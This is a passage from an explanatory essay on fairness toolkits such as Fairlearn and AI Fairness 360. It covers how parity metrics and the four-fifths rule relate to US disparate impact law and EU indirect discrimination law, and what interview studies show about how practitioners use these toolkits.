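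Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the number of flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the threshold was probably too low. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but it might not have fixed the reversed bias, whose cause is still unclear and may partly be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 7.

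The project's staff wanted another year or so to refine the model. But they couldn't be certain that it didn't discriminate, and real applicants were now at risk. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

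A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting could not have resolved that objection. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had found in its own tests that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

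## Does a parity ratio settle whether the law has been broken?

In the United States, a parity ratio can help start a discrimination case but can't decide it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids disparate treatment, such as setting separate thresholds for men and women. It also forbids disparate impact, where an employer uses a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others and can't justify it. An employer can break this second rule without intending to discriminate.

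The Supreme Court established the disparate impact rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements held back Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because of the effect of its requirements. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991.

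### The steps of a US case

A disparate impact case that reaches trial has three stages, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise federal agencies. The person suing (the plaintiff) must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The first stage involves three questions, which makes five in all.

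| Question | Who must prove it | The hiring company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Which practice caused the gap? | Person suing | The software, the interviews or some other step |
| Who belongs in the comparison? | Person suing | Probably the people who applied |
| Is there a meaningful gap? | Person suing | Selection rates of 50% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.60 |
| Is the practice justified? | Employer | Evidence that the scores predict good work |
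| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Person suing | Another model, or another way of choosing |

A toolkit's parity metrics contribute only to the third question.

A gap in hiring may have nothing to do with the software. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white people and the other jobs mostly to white people. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practices responsible. A toolkit analyses one model's decisions separately from the rest of the hiring process, which helps if the model is the practice being challenged. It can't show that the model caused a gap in who was eventually hired.

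The comparison population can change the result. In Watkins and Chen's example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn, an analyst could compare the share of women among those firefighters with women's share of the population of Brooklyn or of New York City. Courts have rejected some cases because the population was too broad, but they haven't ruled out general population figures. A toolkit uses whoever appears in the dataset as the comparison population, without flagging the choice. The hiring company's 300 files describe past employees, so the ratio of 0.60 isn't yet evidence about applicants.

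If the ratio is the same for applicants, the company must justify the software. Among the 300 employees, 80% of those the model recommended had good evaluations, compared with 47% of all employees. This supports the company's case, but a woman suing could argue that managers' evaluations are a biased measure of job performance. The court would have to consider what the job involves and how managers wrote the evaluations.

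A toolkit's mitigation algorithms can help with the last question by producing other models to compare. In the credit study by Microsoft and EY, GridSearch narrowed the gap without significantly changing the average error rate. A plaintiff would want such evidence, but someone must still decide whether the two models serve the business equally well. Watkins and Chen wrote in 2022 that lending regulators might ask a bank to prove it had chosen the least discriminatory model that was valuable enough to the business. A bank that found a better model would have to use it and then repeat the assessment. This gives a cautious company a reason not to look for alternatives, but not looking leaves it less prepared when a plaintiff proposes one.

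### A rule of thumb from 1978

Toolkits take the 0.8 threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In the guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies explained how they would review hiring and promotion (EEOC, 1978). They would generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact.

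The guidelines also contain exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruitment drive has made a group's applicants unusual. For example, if a company advertises widely to women, more women who don't meet its requirements may apply, and women's selection rate may fall even though the company treats each applicant as before.

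The agencies later described the rule in EEOC's *Questions & Answers* as a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition", and as a practical way to keep their attention on serious gaps. Their worked examples show that the ratio can easily mislead.

| Example | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Agencies' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring 48 of 80 white and 12 of 40 Black applicants | 60%, 30% | 0.50 | Adverse impact usually indicated |
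| Hiring 16 of 80 white and 3 of 20 Black applicants | 20%, 15% | 0.75 | No adverse impact without other evidence |
| Hiring 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women | 15%, 10% | 0.67 | Too few hires to tell |
| Rejecting anyone with an arrest record, using national figures | 96% of non-Hispanic white people, 90% of Hispanic people | 0.94 | Adverse impact |

In the second example, hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have given Black applicants the higher hiring rate. In the last example, the ratio is above 0.8, but the policy disqualifies Hispanic people two and a half times as often and the sample is large. A program that compared each ratio with 0.8 would give a different answer from the agencies in three of the four cases.

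The agencies chose a ratio over a significance test because most employers hire few people at a time. A test on a small sample will often miss a large, real difference, while a ratio is easy to calculate. These are good reasons for a regulator to use the rule to decide which employers to question, but much weaker reasons to treat 0.8 as the legal limit. The agencies expressly denied that the rule tolerated "up to 20% discrimination".

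The guidelines also don't cover age or disability, and they don't require comparisons of combined groups such as Black women. The agencies thought a neutral procedure that had no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to affect such a subgroup. A model that favoured Black men and white women over everyone else could therefore pass. However, the agencies did add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

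### Why courts prefer significance tests

Boston's police department used a hair test for cocaine and other drugs from 1999 to 2006. Ten Black plaintiffs, including seven officers the department had fired, challenged the test in the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston* gives the pass rates as over 99% for white people and over 98% for Black people. The impact ratio was therefore at least 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold, yet the court found a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant.

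The city had argued that the gap should also be large enough to matter in practice. The court rejected the four-fifths rule as a test of this and found no other mathematical measure in statutes, regulations or earlier cases (Maatman and Riley, 2014). The judges thought that other parts of the law would filter out trivial claims, because small gaps usually need large samples to reach significance and an employer can always defend itself by showing that a practice is related to the job. A gap between pass rates of 99% and 98%, for example, needs about 1,100 people in each group to be significant at the 5% level.

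Finding a disparate impact didn't settle the case, which returned to the First Circuit in 2016 on the questions of justification and alternatives. The judges held that the department had shown the test to be job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to Mealey's (2017). But they also held that a reasonable fact finder could conclude that a different way of testing would have met the department's needs with less impact on Black officers. After more than two years of further litigation over the same small gap, either side could still win.

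Courts haven't agreed on how small a gap can be and still matter legally. In *Frazier v. Garrison* (1993), the Fifth Circuit treated a difference of 4.5 percentage points as trivial. Significance tests can also give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose an employer picks 10 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women. The chi-square test, which relies on an approximation, gives a 4.7% probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large. Fisher's exact test gives 9.6%. At the usual 5% level, only the first result is significant. Watkins and Chen cite a 2016 San Francisco case in which the two sides' experts used these two tests and reached opposite conclusions.

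Requiring statistical significance is still more defensible than requiring a fixed ratio, because a significance test helps assess whether the gap could be due to chance. But a significant result doesn't show that the gap is unjustified.

### How a guideline became a metric

Watkins and Chen trace the computing version of the rule to *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues. It defines a dataset as having disparate impact if:

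P(C = yes | X = 0) ÷ P(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

Here C is the decision and X is 1 for the majority group and 0 for everyone else. The formula resembles the guideline but differs in three ways. It defines disparate impact as a low ratio, whereas federal agencies using the guideline regard a low ratio as evidence. It covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome, not just employment decisions. It also compares only two groups, in a fixed order, instead of comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate.

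That last change can reverse the result. If a company selects 30% of the majority group and 50% of a minority, the formula gives a ratio of 1.67 and no disparate impact. Under the guideline, the ratio is 0.60 because the majority group's rate is lower. Some toolkits avoid the problem by also flagging ratios above 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8).

Watkins and Chen then examined seven fairness tools as they stood in February 2022. Six suggested an 80% threshold.

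| Tool | How its makers presented the threshold |
|---|---|
| Aequitas | Ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass, for error rates as well as selection rates |
| AI Fairness 360 | A tutorial on medical spending presents a similar range as typically desirable for fairness |
| audit-AI | A ratio above 0.80 is "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" |
| Salesforce Einstein | A demonstration labels the measure "Disparate Impact" |
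| FairPlay's Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Mortgage approvals fall into three bands: below 80%, 80% to 90%, and above 90% |
| H2O.ai | Tutorials flag ratios outside 0.8 to 1.25, though a company paper doubts the threshold's relevance to other measures |
| Fairlearn | No threshold |

Aequitas departed furthest from the 1978 guidelines by applying the range to false positive rates, a use that nothing in the guidelines supports. A medical test with false positive rates of 1.0% and 1.3% for two groups would fail, while one with rates of 50% and 60% would pass.

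Fairlearn's maintainers left the threshold out, but people have used it anyway. In a footnote, Watkins and Chen describe a data scientist who looked for a recommended threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, then found 80% in AI Fairness 360 and used that. People who have computed a ratio naturally want to know whether it is good or bad, so they may look for a threshold in another toolkit if the first doesn't provide one.

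Fairlearn's user guide now has a section titled "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied". The maintainers warn that applying the threshold is wrong in many scenarios and that it has no validity outside US federal employment law. They also worry that a passing ratio may give users "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability". Because a system's fairness does not determine whether it is lawful, or vice versa, they try to avoid legal terms in their documentation.

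Watkins and Chen call the metric "irrelevant" to a legal finding of disparate impact, which seems too strong. Regulators did rely on it when deciding which employers to investigate, a use that Watkins and Chen set aside. The same ratio is also used in court to describe a gap, even where a significance test carries more weight. Their objection applies best to the mortgage and medical examples. The makers of audit-AI built it with hiring in mind, so using the ratio was reasonable, but calling it a legal requirement was a mistake.

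### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law has a similar doctrine, indirect discrimination, but no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must disprove it.

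A shop that excludes part-time staff from its pension scheme is a standard example, because in many places most part-time staff are women. The European Court of Justice considered such a scheme in *Bilka* (1986). The court held that the employer could defend the exclusion only by showing that it met a real business need and was necessary for that purpose.

Claimants can use statistics, but the court hasn't set a threshold at which a gap becomes unlawful. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two women challenged a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that requirement. The court thought this gap of 8.5 percentage points did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller share of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap might be evidence if it persisted over a long period. In Boston, by contrast, a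 gap of about one percentage point was enough for the first stage.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell build on this case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They argue that European judges use the context of each case to decide questions such as which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence is enough. Judges have often relied on common sense, as in cases about part-time staff, and have seldom needed detailed statistics. A developer can't turn this law into a rule that software applies, because its thresholds are deliberately open.

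They also see a danger in this flexibility. A worker can see that a pension rule affects part-time staff, but an applicant can't see that a model gives less weight to certain schools or hobbies. Common sense won't identify the affected group either. Courts will therefore need statistics more often than before, and Wachter and colleagues propose a standard one, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point. It begins with a simple difference:

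demographic disparity = group's share of rejected people − group's share of selected people

At the hiring company, women are 70 of the 170 people rejected (41%) and 30 of the 130 recommended (23%), a disparity of 18 points. Like other measures of conditional disparity, this one then repeats the calculation within categories of similar people and averages the results, weighted by category size. Suppose the company's figures divide as follows between people with and without a trade certificate.

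| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Selection rate, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 90 of 150 | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| Without certificate | 10 of 50 | 15 of 75 | 20% |
| All | 100 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 43% |

Within each category, women make up the same share of those rejected as of those recommended, so the conditional disparity is zero, although the overall impact ratio is still 0.60. Fairlearn's user guide describes a real example in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a higher acceptance rate overall, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, while six showed bias against men.

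Holding the certificate constant is reasonable if the job requires the skills it certifies. But if the company asks for it out of habit, that requirement is the practice a claimant would challenge, and holding the certificate constant hides the disadvantage. A person therefore has to decide whether the requirement is legally justified before the statistic can be interpreted. Wachter and colleagues accept this, since they offer the measure as evidence for judges and not as a test of illegality.

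The measure also understates disparities for very small groups. Suppose a company selects 500 of 1,000 applicants and rejects all ten members of one minority. Those ten make up 2% of the rejected applicants and none of the selected ones, so the measured disparity is only two percentage points.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers, but it doesn't set a legal threshold for a parity gap. Providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Papers written before the change give earlier dates. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime, whether a person or a program makes the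 decision.

### Could algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more hopeful about statistical evidence. They point out that human decisions are very hard to examine. A manager who turns down a woman may give a false reason or not know the real one. Nobody can ask that manager to judge the same application again with only the name changed and no memory of the first attempt.

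An investigator can do that with an algorithm, and can also see which outcome its developers told it to predict, which features they gave it and which records it learned from. Kleinberg and his co-authors distinguish the program that does the training from the screening rule it produces. People make the important choices at the training stage, so an investigator should look for discrimination there. To test a different choice, the investigator can add a feature or change the outcome, train the model again and measure how much of the gap disappears.

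In their hospital study, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues traced an algorithm's bias to the choice of cost as its target and measured the effect of replacing that target. No comparable experiment could have found the source of a bias spread among hundreds of doctors. In a disparate impact case, retraining an algorithm in this way could provide evidence on causation and on alternatives, which a parity ratio alone can't provide.

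The argument depends on access to data and models, as Kleinberg and his co-authors recognise. They call for rules that require organisations to keep both and let investigators examine them. A rejected applicant usually has only an email, not detailed records like those the hospital researchers had.

Derek Mobley had no selection rates for any group when he sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed and accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. So a case can begin without a parity ratio, though Mobley will need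 evidence about other applicants to win.

### US law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, although the law itself remains. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports. Several agencies have acted since then:

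- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which governs organisations that receive federal money.
- In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases. It argued that they exceeded its authority and in effect required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
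- In October 2026, EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported. Arrest records had been the agencies' own example of an adverse impact that the four-fifths rule would miss.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers should assess adverse impact in AI selection tools under existing rules. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025. Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* reports that the agency has since indicated it doesn't intend to pursue any disparate impact claims.

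EEOC may soon rescind the 1978 guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule. The rescission is on its 2026 agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review points out that the agenda states what the agency intends and doesn't change the law. If EEOC rescinds the guidelines, the 80% threshold could remain in the code of fairness toolkits.

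The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 goes further than any of these steps. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, which pushes employers towards race-based decisions. It proposes to treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

| | 1978 guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel, 2026 |
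|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer validates the procedure, usually with a formal study | The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and courts presume that tests and background checks are job-related |
| Cause | An employer with an overall gap checks each part of its process | The person suing must prove which practice caused the gap |
| Alternatives | The employer looks for them as part of its study | The person suing must prove that one is equally effective, including its cost |

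For validation studies, the guidelines list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, and the office argues that few employers can understand them. Under the office's own reading, the hiring company would need to show little more than a plausible connection between its scores and good work. A woman suing would have to prove that another model worked just as well, probably without having seen the company's.

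The opinion could also affect companies that use toolkits to narrow racial gaps. The office considers even a race-neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Under the office's view, a company that used Fairlearn to choose a model with a smaller racial gap might face a similar claim from people who would have fared better under another model. But the *Ricci* majority also said that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Comparing models during development fits that description better than changing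 results after applicants have received them.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the opinion. She argues that the law protects every group equally and forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer with a job-related test has no need to favour anyone. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected qualified women because of a test it couldn't connect to the job. She also objects to the office's use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights, because that case concerned deliberate race-based redistricting.

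The office has a point about incentives, since the Supreme Court warned in 1989 and again in 2015 that liability based on statistics alone could lead to quotas. The office's account of existing law is harder to accept. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled against the employer despite a finding of no discriminatory intent, and the 1991 statute's requirement that the employer prove business necessity does not mention intent.

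For now, the opinion does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, says courts still cite the 1978 guidelines. Employers or their opponents will probably still use the office's arguments in court.

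Neither the four-fifths rule nor the new Office of Legal Counsel opinion governs the age claims in Mobley's suit against Workday, the part of the case with the most potential claimants. The rule doesn't cover age, and the Office expressly left aside the separate statute that does. In May 2025, the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the suit as a group, without deciding whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

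Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while businesses pressed for a narrower version. California's employment regulations have stated since October 2025 that existing discrimination law covers automated decision systems, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. Courts there can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded, so one passing ratio calculated on old data would be weak evidence.

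## Do toolkits sharpen ethical judgement or stand in for it?

The law leaves many decisions to companies, such as which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap to accept. These are ethical decisions as well as technical ones, and a toolkit can't produce a figure until someone has made at least the first two. Some researchers think that having to choose helps people notice and debate decisions they would otherwise make without thinking. Others worry that once people see a figure, they stop asking about anything it leaves out.

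### Metrics as evidence

Rediet Abebe and colleagues argue for measurement in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They describe computing as a diagnostic that can measure social problems precisely and show how they appear in technical systems. They also call it a "formalizer", because a program needs explicit goals and inputs, so people have to write down what they might otherwise leave vague. A manager who reads job applications can favour men for years without ever stating a rule. The hiring company had to state that it wanted people with good evaluations, that a score of 0.5 was high enough and that certain parts of a file counted, so anyone who can see those choices can object to them.

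The hospital algorithm's developers, for example, had specified cost as the target, so Obermeyer and colleagues could question whether cost was a valid measure of health need. ProPublica's reporters likewise turned a general suspicion about COMPAS into counts that Northpointe had to respond to.

In both cases, outsiders took the measurements. But a toolkit usually runs inside the company that built the model, and the company decides whether rejected applicants such as Derek Mobley see the results. The argument that metrics give critics evidence is therefore much stronger for published figures than for a table that only the developers see.

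### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as hiring or criminal justice, and that software can't have it on its own. Programmers work by abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. The paper names five traps that people fall into when the surroundings they ignore matter to fairness.

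- The framing trap is to assess the software without the people who act on its output. Suppose the hiring company adjusts its model to recommend 40% of men and 40% of women. If recruiters then interview 90% of the recommended men and 60% of the recommended women, the interview rates are 36% and 24%.
- A company falls into the portability trap when it moves a solution to a setting where the original assumptions don't hold. The hiring company might equalize true positive rates for a job where a recommendation leads to an interview. If it reuses the model to hire temporary staff straight from the list, a false positive puts an unsuitable person in a job, and nobody has checked those errors.
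- The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on context and on how people reach a decision. A recruiter who rejects a woman because of her sex breaks the law, while one who rejects her because she lacks a required licence usually doesn't. A toolkit's data may contain the same entry for both.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour once the software arrives. Applicants who can afford coaching may learn which phrases raise their scores, and managers may care less about qualities that the score doesn't cover.
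- A company in the solutionism trap looks only for technical answers. If few women apply because the job requires night shifts, the company might do better to change the shifts than to adjust the model.

The formalism trap matters most for the choice of metric. Mathematics can't determine which of two conflicting metrics to use, so Selbst and colleagues base the choice on the setting. They would worry most about false negatives in résumé screening, because these end an applicant's chances, and about false positives in pretrial decisions. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two résumé errors, but the reasoning after it is clear.) They also doubt that any formula is a valid definition of fairness, and Hedden's coin example supports that doubt for most common formulas.

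"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" borrows the term "rhetorical closure" from sociology for a group declaring a problem solved, sometimes by redefining it as one the group can already solve. If developers agree that fairness means a small parity gap, they will call a model with a small gap fair regardless of what happens to the applicants. The paper cites Fairlearn's own reductions method as a standout example of portable design because it puts a "fair wrapper" around any classifier.

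Fairlearn's user guide now teaches all five traps. The critics don't want to abandon measurement, and they accept that a technical solution may be right once its designers have considered each trap. Both sides could agree that metrics are useful to people who think carefully about them. Whether toolkit users do so is a harder question, which several groups of researchers have investigated.

### Thinking aloud with two toolkits

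For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Wesley Deng and colleagues recruited people who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Eleven finished the study. Each participant built a model from the records of about 650 Portuguese secondary-school students to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, participants then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and tried one of them on their model while thinking aloud.

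Nine of them assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none considered whether other features might be proxies. They did this while preparing the data, so the toolkits didn't cause the mistake. A table of selection rates by sex might have revealed it by showing a gap that remained after the feature was removed.

The toolkits influenced how participants framed the problem. Seven people had started by predicting a number, and five of them switched to predicting a category after they saw that the toolkits supported this better. One switched to follow Fairlearn's example notebook. Only two of the 11 participants objected to reshaping a problem to suit the software. The switch can discard important information, because a yes-or-no label puts a student who narrowly needs help in the same category as one who is failing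 badly, and a school with few tutors needs to tell them apart.

Many participants said they would want advice from education experts, lawyers or the people who had collected the data. But when they wrote code, most copied it from tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to reason through the implications of a particular metric or sensitive feature. The time limit may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work.

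Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey. Fifty-six practitioners completed at least one section, but only 21 finished it, so some results rest on very few people. Of the 24 who answered the final question, 14 agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Of the 39 who gave reasons for exploring a toolkit, 32 chose learning about fairness concepts. These users also learn from the example code, and they may take the metric it uses as the definition of fairness.

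### Before and after a tutorial

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. Only those ten took part in a before-and-after comparison. They worked on a model to predict hospital readmissions, received a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a model to predict patients' use of medical services.

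Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed how their model's output might be unfair, compared metrics with one another and with accuracy, and considered ways to reduce a gap. The researchers saw no sign that the toolkits made people more or less attentive to wider harms, such as invasions of privacy, the environmental cost of training a model or the use of a model for a harmful purpose. This is some evidence against the claim that toolkits narrow people's attention, but inexperienced practitioners tended to think of few harms in the first place, which left little room for their attention to narrow.

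The stronger evidence for the critics is that some participants calculated every available metric without considering what it meant, and declared a model satisfactory once it reached values they had often picked arbitrarily.

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None before the study | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Some | 4 of 9 | 19% to 73% |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 | 5% to 48% |

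People with more experience seem to be more critical, but the groups are very small. Fisher's exact test gives an 8% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the first and last rows. People who stay in the field for years may have been more critical from the start. The intervals assume random samples, but the researchers recruited participants through personal networks, social media and the toolkits' own discussion channels.

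Small interview studies are better for finding habits than for measuring how common they are. If one practitioner in five has a habit, a random group of 11 has a 91% chance of including someone with it. The two studies therefore give good evidence that some practitioners copy code without much thought, reshape problems to fit the software and treat a metric as a box to tick. They can't establish whether 20% or 80% of practitioners do these things.

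The before-and-after comparison also had no control group, such as people who discussed ethics with a researcher but saw no toolkit. This is a serious gap because participants credited the discussion more than the toolkit with making them aware of possible harms. Among the wider group of 30, all ten who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by how well they suited the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. None of the four people who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits raised any harms during the interview.

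*Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) also reports on 30 interviews and finds no common standard in developers' concerns or practices. These may be the same interviews, so the paper may not be independent support.

### Practitioners who hadn't come to discuss fairness

People who volunteer for a fairness study probably care about fairness more than most. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, tried to avoid this problem by leaving the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages. They interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries.

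Many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. When asked for an example of a fairness concern, one said that a model of Covid-19 data is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. Another had never heard of fairness in this context. Participants gave better answers as the interviews went on, but by then the interviewers had explained the term to those who needed it.

Some participants did have established practices. A data science manager used planning templates to make sure that teams discussed fairness, broke down results by gender, age and region, and was the only participant who described using fairness metrics to define a system's requirements. Ten of the 26 participants said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and none of the last 14 interviewed described a formal technique for promoting fairness. Teams often put model performance, deadlines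 and missing features ahead of fairness.

These interviews make it less likely that toolkits usually displace careful ethical judgement. Someone who thinks 80% accuracy makes a model fair has no better method for a toolkit to displace, so a table of results by group would be an improvement. The critics' warning fits better in an organisation where people already argue about fairness and might stop once they see a good score.

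### What lay people choose

Toolkits leave the choice of groups, metrics and limits to the user, who is usually a developer. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave these choices to people with no training in AI. The study used a model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad, trained on a well-known German dataset of 1,000 applicants with 20 features. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher, choosing the features that mattered for fairness, picking a metric for each and setting the most unfairness they would accept. The table covers the 26 people whose answers the researchers analysed in full.

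| | Experts' usual practice | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Age, gender and foreign-worker status | Six features on average, and 19 of the 20 chosen at least once |
| Metrics | The same metric or set of metrics for every feature | Different metrics for different features (20 of 26 people) |
| Demographic parity | One of the most common choices | Chosen by nobody |
| Acceptable unfairness | A 10% difference, or a ratio of at least 0.8 | Averages of 3% to 6% for several common choices |

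Participants most often chose to check for unfairness related to gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 people choosing each. Fifteen chose the entry about an applicant's telephone, which one participant called "just nonsense" as a data point. Twelve chose the number of dependents, and ten the purpose of the loan. A standard audit by age and sex would miss these last three concerns.

Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. In this study, it meant that a person's prediction should stay the same if only that feature changed. In another 28 pairings, participants designed their own metric, mostly by combining existing ones. For example, some wanted both a check on each individual and equal treatment of qualified people in different groups.

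The contrast with experts is less firm than it appears in the table. No experts did the same exercise, so the middle column relies on earlier literature. All but one of the 30 people recruited had a university degree, and 19 were aged 20 to 30. The limits also apply to different measures, such as a 10% difference between groups and a 6% departure from counterfactual fairness, and the 0.8 ratio comes from US employment guidance rather than lending. Participants lost nothing by setting strict limits, and some of those limits would have been impossible to check because the test data contained only 200 applicants. If 60 were women and the model approved about 75% of each sex, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points.

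The metrics lay people choose can also have technical weaknesses. The counterfactual test misses proxies, just as changing the race entry in the bank's files would, so a panel that chose it would need someone to explain the problem.

Still, the exercise worked much as Abebe and colleagues would hope. Participants had to say whom they wanted to protect and how much unfairness they would tolerate, and ten of the 26 changed their priorities along the way. The participants had plenty of time and a researcher beside them to answer questions, unlike a developer who copies code to meet a deadline.

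The study also illustrates the formalism trap. Luo and colleagues excluded four of the 30 people they recruited because these participants thought a fair model should be built from information about whether a person could afford the loan, and did not judge fairness by comparing the model's results. Excluding them kept the analysis consistent, but a company that did the same would discard the views of more than one person in eight because those views didn't fit the procedure.

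### Prompts, checklists and panels

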